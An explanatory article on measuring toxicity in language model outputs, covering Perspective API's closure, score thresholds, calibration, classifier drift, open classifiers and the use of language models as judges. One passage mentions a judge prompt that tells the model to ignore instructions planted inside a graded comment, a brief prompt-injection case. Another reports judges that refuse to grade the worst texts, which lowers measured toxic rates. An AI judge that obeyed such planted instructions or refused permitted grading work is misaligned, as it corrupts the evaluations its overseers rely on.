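# Using an instruction-tuned language model instead of a score threshold to measure toxicity, and whether the result is valid

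## How the toxicity of model outputs is measured

Language models learn from large collections of text, much of it from the web, and some of what they produce is rude, disrespectful, hateful or threatening. Researchers call such language toxic, although their definitions differ. To compare two models or test a safety measure, they usually report a toxic rate, the share of a model's outputs that are labelled toxic. People could do the labelling, but Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* that human annotation is increasingly expensive and can do lasting psychological harm to annotators. Researchers therefore nearly always use another model to label the outputs.

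Suppose a language model is asked to continue a remark about city transport and writes, "Only an idiot would take the night bus." A researcher can label that sentence with a score classifier, a model trained on human-labeled comments that returns a number between 0 and 1, and compare the number with a threshold. If the score is 0.62, the sentence counts as toxic at a threshold of 0.5, a very common choice, but not at 0.75. Alternatively, the researcher can show the sentence to a judge, a language model that follows written instructions, and ask whether the text is toxic. The judge answers yes or no, so the researcher can count the yes answers without choosing a threshold.

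Researchers have used both score thresholds and instruction-tuned models for years, sometimes in the same work. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), the paper behind Stanford's HELM benchmark, scores model outputs with a classifier and counts those at 0.5 or above as toxic. HELM also gives models a reader comment from a news site and the question "Is the passage above toxic?", but this tests the models and does not measure the toxicity of their outputs. *The Constant in HATE* (2024) used both methods on Reddit comments. It prompted GPT-4 to label them "toxic" or "non-toxic", and it also applied a threshold of 0.75 to scores from a classifier.

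### Perspective API and its closure

The classifier in all of these cases is Perspective API, a free online service that Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered since 2017. It covers 18 languages. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a comment as toxic when it is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably make someone leave the conversation. A program sends the service a piece of text and a list of attributes, and the service returns a score for each attribute. Toxicity is the main one; the others include severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack and threat. In an example from Google's *Get started with Perspective API*, a friendly greeting gets a low toxicity score and another comment gets 0.9.

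The service does not return a verdict. Whoever uses it decides where toxic begins.

The score is usually interpreted as the share of people who would perceive a text as toxic, so it does not measure how bad the text is. *Polarized Patterns of Language Toxicity and Sentiment of Debunking Posts* (2025), for example, takes a score of 0.7 to mean that 7 out of 10 people would perceive the comment as toxic. On that interpretation, a mild insult that everybody recognises could score higher than a veiled threat that half of its readers miss.

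*Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Perspective API's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, while the instructions for human annotators let either condition suffice. The classifier therefore learned a somewhat wider idea of toxicity than the published one. The paper also reports that the service scored only the first 501 characters of each text. This limit hardly matters for a short comment, but a chatbot's answer is often much longer, and an insult in its last paragraph would go unscored.

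Jigsaw will close Perspective on 31 December 2026 because, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, AI capabilities have evolved and demand for a standalone tool of this kind has fallen. Jigsaw stopped taking new requests for access in February 2026 and offers no direct help with migration. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, 61 of which used it to evaluate language models. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) still used it to measure the toxicity of seven models, citing its established credibility in academic research. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million text snippets from 77 datasets, so some comparison with earlier results will remain possible. But researchers will not be able to score new models' outputs with Perspective after 2026, so they have to choose a successor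 now.

### From prompts to a toxic rate

A single label is little evidence about a model, so researchers combine many labels into a summary number. Most later work follows the procedure that Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) introduced in *RealToxicityPrompts*. They started with OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and scored its sentences with Perspective. Toxic sentences are fairly rare online, and a random sample would have contained few of them, so they drew 25,000 sentences from each quarter of the scale (0 to 0.25, 0.25 to 0.5, and so on), 100,000 in all. They then cut each sentence in half, used the first half as a prompt, and scored each half again separately with Perspective. About 22,000 prompts scored as toxic and about 77,000 as non-toxic.

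To test a model, the researcher gives it one of these prompts and has it continue the text for up to 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model picks each token partly at random from among the likelier candidates, so the same prompt can give different continuations. The researcher collects 25 continuations per prompt and sends each one, without the prompt, to Perspective. The researcher keeps the results for toxic and non-toxic prompts separate, because producing toxic text in response to a toxic prompt is a different problem from producing it unprovoked.

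Each prompt then has 25 scores. Here, $s_{ij}$ is the score of continuation $j$ of prompt $i$, with $N$ prompts and $k$ continuations of each. Researchers summarize these scores in three ways.

- Expected maximum toxicity takes the highest score among a prompt's continuations and averages it over all prompts: $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j s_{ij}$. It describes the worst case.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation reaches 0.5, that is, for which $\max_j s_{ij} \geq 0.5$.
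- Toxic fraction is the share of all $N \times k$ continuations that reach 0.5. HELM uses it as its main toxicity metric, and it is the plain toxic rate.

The three metrics can differ widely for the same model. If, for every prompt, 24 continuations score 0.1 and one scores 0.6, expected maximum toxicity is 0.6, toxicity probability is 100%, and toxic fraction is 4%. Expected maximum toxicity uses no threshold but requires a score, so it can't be computed from a judge's yes-or-no answers. The other two require only a label for each text.

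(Even the threshold has a loose end. Pozzobon and colleagues noticed that the 2020 paper counts a score of exactly 0.5 as toxic while its code does not.)

The number of continuations matters much more. *Aya Model* (2024) notes that expected maximum toxicity and toxicity probability both rise with the number of continuations sampled, because each one is another chance of a toxic output. If each continuation had a 2% chance of being toxic, independently of the rest, toxicity probability would be about 40% with 25 continuations and about 10% with five. HELM's leaderboard used five, so AIMS's *RealToxicityPrompts*, a catalogue entry for the benchmark, warns that the resulting figures are not directly comparable with the original ones.

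Gehman and colleagues found that GPT-3, then a new model, had a toxicity probability of 87% on toxic prompts and 50% on non-toxic ones, meaning that half of the non-toxic prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. Three years later, in *DecodingTrust*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the test on GPT-4, which was trained to follow instructions and avoid offensive content. With an ordinary instruction to be helpful, GPT-4 had a toxicity probability of 0.3% on a sample of 1,200 non-toxic prompts and 31% on 1,200 prompts that the dataset marks as especially challenging. When they instructed it to be rude, both figures rose to 100%.

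Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-3 again and got 31% on non-toxic prompts, where the earlier study got 50%. The gap is hard to interpret because the two studies used different samples of prompts and Jigsaw had retrained Perspective in the meantime, often without announcing it. The 0.5 threshold is still used despite these changes. *aiXamine* (2025), a platform for testing the safety of language models, applies it to completions of toxic prompts from the same dataset and reports the share that counts as safe.

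### Checking an instrument against people

Any of these labels can be wrong, and an instrument can be wrong in two directions. The standard check is to have people label a sample of the same texts and to treat their answers as the human reference labels. Here are invented counts for 1,000 model outputs:

| | Instrument: toxic | Instrument: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: toxic | 80 | 20 | 100 |
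| People: not toxic | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

The true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of toxic texts that the instrument flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it wrongly flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. These two rates make up the instrument's operating point, and moving a score classifier's threshold changes both. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are toxic, here 80 of 125, or 64%. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ into one number, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is high only when both are high. Here it is 0.71.

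In this example, the instrument measures a toxic rate of 12.5% when the rate by human labels is 10%. Suppose another model produces only 10 toxic texts in 1,000, and the instrument keeps the same operating point. It correctly flags 8 of the 10 and wrongly flags about 50 of the other 990. The measured toxic rate is now nearly 6%, against a true 1%, and only about one flag in seven is correct. As toxicity becomes rarer, false alarms make up more of the measured rate, and newer models write toxic text far less often than GPT-3 did, at least when nobody is trying to provoke them.

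Published error measures for judges look much like those for classifiers. Arize, which sells evaluation software, reports in *Toxicity* a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 1.0 for GPT-4o, now an old model, on a set of comments called WikiToxic. The judge missed essentially no toxic comments, and about one in seven of its flags was wrong. These figures are specific to WikiToxic's mix of toxic and harmless comments, and precision would fall on a collection with a smaller share of toxic comments.

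Error counts describe how an instrument did on one sample. Three further properties decide how far anyone can rely on it elsewhere.

An instrument is reliable if it gives the same result when nothing relevant has changed. The simplest check is to measure the same thing twice. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) adopts this check, called test-retest reliability, from the social sciences.

Validity means that an instrument measures what its users say it measures. A judge that answered "no" to every text would be perfectly reliable but would not measure toxicity. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into two requirements: the verdict must stay the same after an edit that leaves the relevant property alone, and it must change after a small edit that alters that property. In the sentence about the idiot, replacing "night bus" with "late bus" should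 leave the label unchanged, while replacing "idiot" with "nurse" should change it.

A measure of toxicity can also be less valid for some kinds of text than for others. Gehman and colleagues compared their own judgements with Perspective's and agreed with it on 88% of 100 web documents, but on only 80% of 100 texts generated by the language model GPT-2. The correlation between their judgements and Perspective's scores also fell, from 0.83 to 0.65. The samples are small and three of the researchers made the judgements themselves, but the drop is consistent with the concern that a tool trained on human comments works less well on model outputs.

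Calibration applies to scores: among texts that score 0.7, about 70% should be toxic by the reference labels. Whether Perspective has this property depends on where one looks. Gehman and colleagues treated its score as a probability because Jigsaw had adjusted the raw outputs with isotonic regression, a method for bringing scores into line with observed frequencies. Hartmann and colleagues call the scores uncalibrated, because Jigsaw normalised them on a dataset that was half toxic and half not, which no real collection resembles. Both descriptions can be right. In a half-and-half dataset, a score of 0.7 would go with 7 toxic texts for every 3 harmless ones. In the collection from the table, with nine harmless texts for each toxic one, the same score would go with 7 toxic texts for every 27 harmless ones, and only about 21% of the texts at 0.7 would be toxic. (This assumes that toxic and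 harmless texts each look much as they did in Jigsaw's dataset.)

Perspective will soon be unavailable, and researchers disagree about what should replace it. Some would keep using a score classifier and state the threshold openly. Others would ask a language model whether each output is toxic and count the yes answers. A third group wants either kind of label checked and corrected against human labels before anyone reports it. The disagreement is over four questions: whether using a language model removes the threshold or only hides it, whether the model's answers are stable, whether they match human judgement, and whether one model can fairly grade another.

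## The case for a score classifier with a stated threshold

A score classifier gives repeatable results. As long as nobody changes its weights (the numbers it acquired in training), the same text gets the same score at any time and on any computer. Classifiers are also cheap and fast. Perspective was free and, as Hartmann and colleagues note, answered in about 100 milliseconds. *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (Howard, Fraser and colleagues, 2024) used Perspective to measure toxicity in over 57 million responses from models that answer questions about images, because no team of people could have read them all.

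Researchers can also store scores and apply a different threshold later. Suppose a team has scored a million outputs and reported the share at 0.5 or above, and a reviewer thinks 0.5 is too low. The team can recount at 0.7 in seconds, without running any model. *Personalized Content Moderation and Emergent Outcomes* (2024) scored every comment in its sample once with Perspective, then removed the comments above various thresholds to simulate users who tolerate more or less toxicity. If a language model has given only yes-or-no answers, a researcher who wants a stricter judge has to write a new prompt and label every text again.

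A stated threshold may still be a bad one, but readers can see the rule and try another.

### Measures that need no single threshold

Researchers who dislike choosing a threshold can still use a classifier and report the toxic rate at many thresholds. Let $R(t)$ be the share of a model's outputs that score at least $t$. If model A has a lower $R(t)$ than model B at every $t$, then A ranks as less toxic regardless of the threshold. Sometimes the curves cross. Suppose 6% of A's outputs score at least 0.5 and 1% score at least 0.8, while B's rates are 4% and 2%. A then ranks as more toxic at 0.5 but less toxic at 0.8. A single toxic rate, whether from a classifier or a judge, would hide this reversal.

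The mean score is simpler still, and it has a neat relation to the sweep:

$$\bar{s} = \int_0^1 R(t)\,dt$$

The mean score is the toxic rate averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Its weakness is that thresholds near 0 count as much as thresholds near 1. A model with 990 outputs at 0.05 and 10 at 0.9 has a mean of 0.0585. A model whose 1,000 outputs all score 0.06 has a slightly higher mean, although it wrote nothing that anyone would call toxic. Expected maximum toxicity avoids this problem because it uses only the highest-scoring continuation for each prompt.

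Howard and colleagues used sets of generated pictures that showed the same occupation and scene and varied only the person's apparent race, gender or physical characteristics, such as age or weight. For each set, they subtracted the lowest toxicity score among a model's responses from the highest, and they reported the mean and 90th percentile of these gaps. When they asked the model BakLLaVA for five keywords describing the person, the mean gap was 0.20 across the sets that varied race and gender, and the 90th percentile was 0.30. Counting only the responses that pass a 0.5 threshold would miss a rise from 0.1 to 0.4 caused by changing the person in the picture.

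The area under the curve (AUC) also tests the classifier itself, without a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen toxic text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection* (Vidgen, Staton and colleagues, 2020) reports an AUC of 0.90 for Perspective on 1,000 tweets sent to British election candidates, and 0.75 for an academic hate-speech classifier on a similar sample. *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021) reports 0.86 for Perspective on a different set of tweets. By this measure, Perspective ranks texts in roughly the right order, at least on social media.

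### Do people agree with high scores?

Tweets are similar to the comments on which Jigsaw trained Perspective, but model outputs are less so. Among these studies, the fullest human check for model outputs is in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, by Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021). They used three methods, separately and in combination, to make a language model less toxic: removing documents with high Perspective scores from its training data, rejecting outputs that another classifier scored as toxic, and steering the model away from toxic wording as it wrote. At least three people then rated each of 300 continuations from each version of the model. Because high scores had become rare, the researchers picked extra texts from the top of Perspective's scale and weighted the results to compensate.

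The versions with lower average Perspective scores also had lower average human ratings, with few exceptions. For the original model, the higher a text scored, the more likely people were to call it toxic. Perspective scores would therefore have been enough to tell whether a safety measure had worked at all.

But high scores were much less reliable once the model produced less toxic text. Among continuations that scored above 0.75, people rated far fewer as toxic than expected from their scores, and the gap grew with the strength of the intervention. After the strongest interventions, most of these were false positives. Harmless mentions of minority groups caused many of them. In the version with the most heavily filtered training data, 30% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

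Part of the explanation is that false alarms make up a larger share of flagged texts when toxic texts are rare. The strongest combinations had cut toxicity probability on non-toxic prompts from 44% to 1%, and Welbl and colleagues doubted whether lowering the automatic metric further would mean less toxicity for people.

False alarms can also create differences between groups. Welbl and colleagues prompted the most heavily filtered version with tweets in African-American English and with tweets in a dialect associated with white Americans. Perspective gave a toxicity probability of 22% for the first and 14% for the second. The average human ratings were 0.02 and 0.04, with margins of error large enough to make the difference meaningless. (They had only 100 texts for each combination of model and dialect.)

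The human ratings are also inexact, with agreement among raters of 0.48 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) also found a tilt towards false alarms. Judged against participants' ratings, Perspective erred more often by flagging harmless comments than by missing toxic ones, and the disagreement grew as scores rose. The paper also found that adding spaces to "nofuckingbody" raised its score from 0.21 to 0.93.

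### Where the thresholds come from

Published thresholds for Perspective vary a good deal, and so does the care with which researchers chose them.

Gehman and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.5 because they read the score as a probability, so that a text scoring above 0.5 is more likely toxic than not. They didn't tune the threshold on human labels, though they checked a small sample.

*The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* chose a threshold of 0.531. It had crowd workers label 3,000 randomly selected tweets, used one part of them to find a threshold that balanced precision and recall, and tested it on another part, where accuracy was 82% and F1 was 0.63. *Sadness, Anger, or Anxiety* (2023), a study of replies on Twitter, tried thresholds in steps of 0.1 and found that 0.6 agreed best with a hand-labelled sample, at 95% accuracy. GPT-3.5, by now a very old model, was less accurate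 when asked for yes-or-no labels. The 95% is probably slightly too high, because the study used the same sample to choose the threshold and to measure its accuracy.

Howard and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.3 for Perspective when they compared it with human labels. Three of them labelled 50 responses, ten from each fifth of the scale, and agreed almost perfectly (0.88 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Adding Perspective as a fourth annotator at that threshold left agreement at 0.88. On another 50 responses, which all described a Black person, agreement among the three was 0.86, but adding Perspective lowered it to 0.72. Perspective wrongly flagged, for example, a description of a Black woman in police uniform with a gun in her holster. A threshold that fits one set of texts can therefore fit another less well, even when the same model wrote both.

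At the upper end, Vidgen and colleagues say Jigsaw recommends a threshold of 0.8 for moderation. Hartmann and colleagues mention 0.7 as a typical threshold, which researchers choose ad hoc and often don't report.

Some variation in thresholds is reasonable. A moderator who deletes posts wants few false alarms and so needs a high threshold, while a researcher looking for rare offensive outputs would rather read some harmless ones than miss any. But different thresholds make the resulting rates hard to compare. In the election data, the candidate Ivan Lewis received two tweets that scored above 0.8 and ten that scored above 0.7, so lowering the threshold by 0.1 multiplied the count by five. It also changed when the abuse appeared to happen. For Diane Abbott, who received 126,000 tweets, the pattern over time was much less sensitive to the method. Newer language models produce few toxic texts,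 so their toxicity rates, like Lewis's count, will depend heavily on the threshold.

Sometimes no threshold makes the scores agree well with human labels. Hartmann and colleagues cite a comparison of Perspective scores with human labels of political incivility in congressional tweets, where the best F1 at any threshold was 0.33. Incivility isn't quite what Perspective was built to detect, and they argue that researchers have used its toxicity score for incivility, hate speech and model safety without showing that it measures them.

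### Whether a score is a probability

The usual justification for a threshold of 0.5 depends on a score of 0.5 meaning a 50% chance of toxicity. Gehman and colleagues interpreted the score this way, but Hartmann and colleagues think this interpretation is wrong. Vidgen and colleagues tested it on real text.

The sample contained 50 tweets from each twentieth of Perspective's scale, 1,000 in all, and five trained annotators each labelled every tweet without seeing its score. The average score was about 0.5, so about 500 of the tweets would have been toxic if the scores had been calibrated for them. Individual annotators labelled between 12 and 103 tweets as toxic. A tweet with a score of 0.7 had roughly a 20% chance of being labelled toxic by a majority of the annotators.

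All five annotators gave much lower rates than the scores implied, which makes it harder to blame the annotators for the gap, even though they agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.37) and had only Jigsaw's one-sentence definition to go on. The even split that Hartmann and colleagues object to would produce this kind of error. Vidgen and colleagues also had a different understanding of why Jigsaw adjusted the scores, which was mainly to let moderators keep using 0.8 after each update. A score can serve that purpose without being a probability in any particular collection.

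The same sample gave Perspective an AUC of 0.90, so it ranked the tweets well even though the scores themselves were wrong. Counting texts above a threshold requires only a correct ranking and a sensible threshold. Threshold-free measures such as averages and gaps require more, because they treat the step from 0.1 to 0.3 as equal to the step from 0.7 to 0.9. Vidgen and colleagues warn that a text with twice the score isn't necessarily twice as likely to be abusive, and they found that adding up the raw scores greatly overstated the amount of abuse. Replacing a threshold with a mean score avoids choosing an arbitrary number but relies on an assumption about the scale that was false in this case.

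Perspective's scores can be converted into more accurate probabilities. Vidgen and colleagues fitted a conversion curve to four fifths of their labelled tweets and tested it on the rest. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, fell from 0.25 to 0.06. A classifier that assigned every tweet a probability of 0.5 would get 0.25. Fitting the curve requires human labels from the collection under study, which adds to the cost.

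### When the classifier changes

Everything so far depends on the classifier staying the same, but Perspective changed. Pozzobon and colleagues measured the effect of the changes by rescoring old texts.

They first rescored the prompts of *RealToxicityPrompts*, which Gehman and colleagues had scored by September 2020. The dataset's texts had not changed, but by February 2023 the number of prompts scoring above 0.5 had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. About 10,000 prompts had gone from toxic to non-toxic, and only 232 had gone the other way. (The paper describes this as a 49% fall, but its own counts give 46%.) After the full sentences were rescored, the top quarter of the scale held about 5,200 of them instead of 25,000, and the bottom quarter held about 48,600.

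Next they rescored the outputs of the 37 models then in the HELM benchmark, which had been running for only about six months. The toxic fraction changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed places in the ranking. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 10.7% to 9.0%, which moved it from 35th place to 23rd. This small change moved it so far because many models had similar scores. After rescoring, the models in 17th and 34th place were less than two percentage points apart. The least toxic models barely moved. HELM had scored each model when it was added, so a model's rank depended partly on when it joined the benchmark.

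Research on safety measures had the same problem. The UDDIA paper reported an expected maximum toxicity of 33.2% for its method. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs only months later, they got 23.6%. The UDDIA paper had taken its results for competing methods from an earlier study instead of rescoring those methods' outputs. When everything was rescored together, UDDIA compared less well with the other methods than it had in the published figures.

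Researchers commonly score new continuations but keep the 2020 labels for the prompts, which makes models look less toxic than they do when both are scored at the same time. Presumably, many prompts still labeled toxic are mild by the newer standard and lead to milder continuations.

Stating the threshold did not prevent this. The threshold was 0.5 throughout, but the 2020 and 2023 versions of the classifier scored the same texts differently, so the same threshold could give them different labels. Pozzobon and colleagues therefore advise researchers to publish their models' outputs with the scores and the date of scoring, and to rescore other people's outputs before comparing. For benchmarks that keep adding models, they suggest running a fixed set of control texts through the classifier each time. If the scores of the control texts change, every model's outputs need rescoring.

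### Open classifiers with fixed versions

Defenders of classifiers can fairly reply that the drift came from using a service that its owner could retrain at any time. A researcher can rule it out by downloading an open classifier and naming the exact version. Hartmann and colleagues call Detoxify the most used open alternative to Perspective. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* (2024) reports that on tweets, Detoxify's scores have a correlation of 0.85 with Perspective's, compared with 0.72 for OpenAI's moderation service. An alternative to Perspective need not be worse. Hanley and Durumeric, at Stanford, have released a classifier built on the language model DeBERTa that outperforms Perspective on the test portion of Civil Comments, a large collection of labelled comments.

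These results are less independent than they look. Detoxify was trained on datasets that Jigsaw published for three public competitions, so we should expect it to resemble Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues make a similar point about benchmarks whose labels come from the annotation scheme behind Perspective. A high score on such a benchmark shows that a classifier has reproduced the scheme, but not whether the scheme captures toxicity.

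There are several reasons to doubt that Jigsaw's Perspective classifier measures toxicity accurately. Jigsaw's definition assumes that toxic comments drive people away, but in one experiment people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic posts from their feeds. Perspective also scored each text without knowing who was speaking to whom, so it could not distinguish a slur used as an insult from the same word reclaimed by the group it targets. Its scores were also inconsistent across languages. In one reported case, an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 and the same insult in English scored 0.97.

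These faults spread widely because so many people relied on the tool. Of the 241 papers in their survey, 83 tested Perspective as a baseline and 18 criticised it. The other 140 used it as an instrument: 61 to evaluate language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter training data. (Some of the trouble comes from using one tool both to label training data and to grade the resulting models, which is a problem for judges as well.)

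Using a fixed version doesn't solve these problems. According to its own documentation, Detoxify tends to score profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent, and may be biased against vulnerable minorities. It covers only seven languages, fewer than half as many as Perspective. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no successor to Perspective has both a fixed, citable version and a clear account of what it measures and where it stops working. Detoxify inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. OpenAI's moderation service can change without being renamed, as Perspective did. Guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to label text as safe or unsafe under a written policy, let researchers supply the definition, but researchers seldom track versions of the policy text.

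That verdict is a little harsher than the evidence supports. Hartmann and colleagues checked the alternatives against a list of requirements and ran no tests of their own. They also acknowledge that Perspective's faults are so well known partly because Jigsaw published so much about it, and that closed competitors may be no better. Their practical advice is fairly close to the defenders' position. Until something better exists, they want researchers to use open models with clear versions, and to base new evaluations on human labels where possible or on calibrated open classifiers reported alongside them.

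A fixed classifier does become outdated, which Perspective's retraining was meant to prevent. A classifier frozen in 2024 has no training data on slurs and coded insults that first appear in 2026. Its users will eventually need a new version, and their toxic rates will shift again. With open weights, though, they can run both versions on the same outputs and publish the difference. Perspective's users could not do that because Jigsaw never let them choose a version.

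## The case for asking a language model

A score classifier learns its definition of toxicity in training, and the researcher adds a threshold. With a language model as the judge, the researcher writes the definition in ordinary language and asks the model a question about each text. The model needs no further training, and the researcher can change the definition in a minute.

### How a judge produces a toxic rate

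The researcher writes a prompt explaining what to look for and how to answer. A prompt in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), for example, lists six kinds of toxic comment, from general abuse to threats and identity hate, and requires a single digit as the answer, 1 for toxic and 0 for not toxic. It also instructs the model to ignore any instructions inside the comment, since a comment could contain one to answer 0. A program runs the model on the prompt with each text inserted and records the answers, and the toxic rate is the share of 1s.

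There are two ways to read the answer. The researcher can let the model write a reply and search it for the expected word. Or the researcher can look at the model's logits, the numbers it gives to every possible next token before it writes anything. A higher logit means a more probable token. If $z_{\text{yes}}$ and $z_{\text{no}}$ are the logits of "yes" and "no", the probability of "yes", leaving all other tokens aside, is

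$$p = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

Suppose the judge gives "yes" a logit of 3.1 and "no" a logit of 2.4 for the sentence about the idiot on the night bus. Then $p$ is about 0.67, and the sentence counts as toxic because "yes" is more probable, which is equivalent to using a threshold of 0.5 on $p$. If the model instead sampled its answer from these probabilities, it would answer "no" about one time in three.

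Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues (2024), in *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations*, compare the logits for "yes" and "no". This always produces a label, but it requires access to the logits, which not every commercial model offers. It also hides refusals, because it returns a label even when the model is much more likely to begin an apology than to write either word.

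Such failures are visible when the model writes its answer. *HELM Safety* (Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) tested several judges on DBRX-Instruct's answers to harmful requests. GPT-4o graded every answer, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet graded only 73% of them. Across the runs, most failures were refusals, and the rest were badly formatted output. Judge output with XML-style tags around each part failed least often. The models are old now, but anyone who uses a judge still has to decide how to handle missing labels.

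Missing labels can make the measured toxic rate too low because judges tend to refuse the worst texts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 outputs are toxic, and a judge refuses to grade 27 of the toxic ones but labels the rest correctly. The toxic rate among the labeled texts is 73 in 973, or 7.5%, while the true rate is 10%.

### Scales, rubrics and policies

A judge can rate how toxic a text is instead of answering yes or no. *CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) uses a scale from 0 (harmless) to 2 (extremely toxic). Its prompt defines toxicity as hate speech, harassment, threats or dehumanisation, and lists seven kinds of content to look for. The list includes profanity only when it is meant to attack someone, so a friendly "this is fucking great" should get a 0.

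Some judges break the task into smaller questions. In Confident AI's toxicity metric, a model extracts the opinions in an answer and counts how many are toxic. The score is the toxic share, so an answer with nine polite opinions and one vicious one gets 0.1, although a yes-or-no judge would probably call the whole answer toxic. On Scale AI's leaderboard for harmful answers, several judges answer yes-or-no questions written for each prompt. The harm score is the percentage of questions to which most judges answer yes.

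A judge can also give reasons for its scores. The HELM Safety judges do this, so a person who disagrees with a score can read the reasons given for it. If the reasoning comes before the verdict, it can also affect the verdict. The drawback is the extra computation, because the model has to write a paragraph for every text instead of a single token.

For broader safety evaluations, researchers often give the judge a written policy. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), the judge receives a safety policy, the user's request and the model's response, and is asked to answer "safe" or "unsafe". Fine-tuned guard models also apply a written policy, but Kaiyom and colleagues found that the limitations of one, Meta's Llama Guard 3, ruled it out for some combinations of model and test.

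*Optimus* (Cheruvu, Kanchi and colleagues, 2026) uses the most indirect version of this approach. It gives a conversation to Llama-2-Chat, an old model that Meta trained to refuse harmful requests, and asks the model whether writing the next turn is safe. A "no" counts as a toxic label. The method relies on the model's trained caution and gives it no definition of toxicity.

### From self-diagnosis to routine use

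The idea is older than chatbots that follow instructions. In *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021) tested whether a language model could recognise toxic text, including text it had written. They put a sentence in quotation marks and asked "Does the above text contain" followed by a description such as "a threat". They then compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" using the formula above.

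Schick and colleagues tested models from the GPT-2 and T5 families on sentences that GPT-2 had generated. For each of six attributes, they took the 10,000 sentences with the highest Perspective scores and the 10,000 with the lowest. The smallest model did no better than chance, while the largest, with 11 billion parameters, averaged 87.3% accuracy. However, sentences from the two ends of the scale are easier to tell apart than a random sample, and "accuracy" meant agreement with Perspective, which also supplied the descriptions of the attributes. The first version of the method also still had a tuned threshold, because Schick and colleagues used 2,000 separate examples to choose the cut-off for "Yes".

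In *Toxicity Detection with Generative Prompt-based Inference*, Wang and Chang (2022) dropped the tuned threshold and counted a text as toxic when "Yes" was more probable than "No". They tested this rule with a version of GPT-2 on three collections of human-labeled social media posts. The average of the F1 scores for toxic and harmless posts was between 0.50 and 0.55, compared with 0.50 for guessing. On one collection, a list of bad words reached 0.65.

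They got better results by measuring how probable the post was after an instruction to write something toxic, and after an instruction to write something non-toxic, than by asking a yes-or-no question. With a few unlabelled posts added as examples, this method raised the average F1 to between 0.57 and 0.60. One explanation they offered for the poor yes-or-no results was that GPT-2's training data might not have included such questions about toxicity. Developers have since trained models to answer questions of all kinds, and almost everyone now uses the simpler yes-or-no form.

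The practice has spread to HELM. The original benchmark measured toxicity by counting Perspective scores of 0.5 or above. HELM Safety, which Kaiyom and colleagues released in November 2024, uses language models to grade answers in four of its five tests. The fifth is a multiple-choice test of social bias. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B each score an answer, and HELM uses the mean. Kaiyom and colleagues chose this pair because both did well on existing benchmarks and other candidates sometimes refused to grade.

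The subject of the measurement changed too. HELM Safety mostly tests whether a model complies with harmful requests, for example to harass someone or commit fraud. None of its tests has a model continue ordinary web text, so its scores don't replace the old toxic rate. Some are also close to the maximum of 1, which is the best score. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists six models with scores between 0.96 and 1.00 on a set of attacks written by human testers. Stanford AIMS's *Anthropic Red Team*, a catalogue entry for that test, now marks it as saturated. On HarmBench, a harder test, the same six models scored between 0.40 and 0.98.

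Classifiers remain common, even in papers that also use judges. Saadatinia and colleagues measure toxicity mainly with Detoxify, a classifier, and use a judge, GPT-5.4 mini, as a second measure. Cheruvu and colleagues use a judge to find toxic examples in training data, but they measure the finished chatbot's toxicity with a classifier they trained themselves.

### Why researchers choose a judge

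The most obvious advantage of using a language model is that researchers don't have to find a threshold for each new dataset. Researchers using Perspective have chosen thresholds as different as 0.3 and 0.6 after comparing its scores with human labels. A language model can apply the same yes-or-no rule to every dataset and needs no labelled sample to start. This matters to Cheruvu and colleagues because they want to protect chatbots from toxic training data when they don't know what kind of toxicity it contains.

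However, researchers who use a language model still do some tuning, on the wording of the prompt instead of the score threshold. Wang and Chang reported results for the best prompt they had found for each dataset, which they could identify only by checking against the labels. Cheruvu and colleagues averaged the judge's answers over ten wordings of the prompt because models are sensitive to phrasing. They also used a 13-billion-parameter judge for one kind of toxicity and a 7-billion-parameter judge for another, choosing whichever had scored better on each.

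A prompt also states the definition openly, so readers can see it and change it. In one of Wang and Chang's datasets, only attacks on groups count as hate speech, not personal insults. When they replaced "offensive or toxic content" in the prompt with a mention of ethnic slurs and insults to Black people, the average F1 on that dataset rose from 0.39 to 0.54. Rodríguez and colleagues put dictionary definitions into a similar prompt and used the same judge to decide whether texts were about football, clouds, churches or four other subjects. With classifiers, they would have had to find or train one for each subject.

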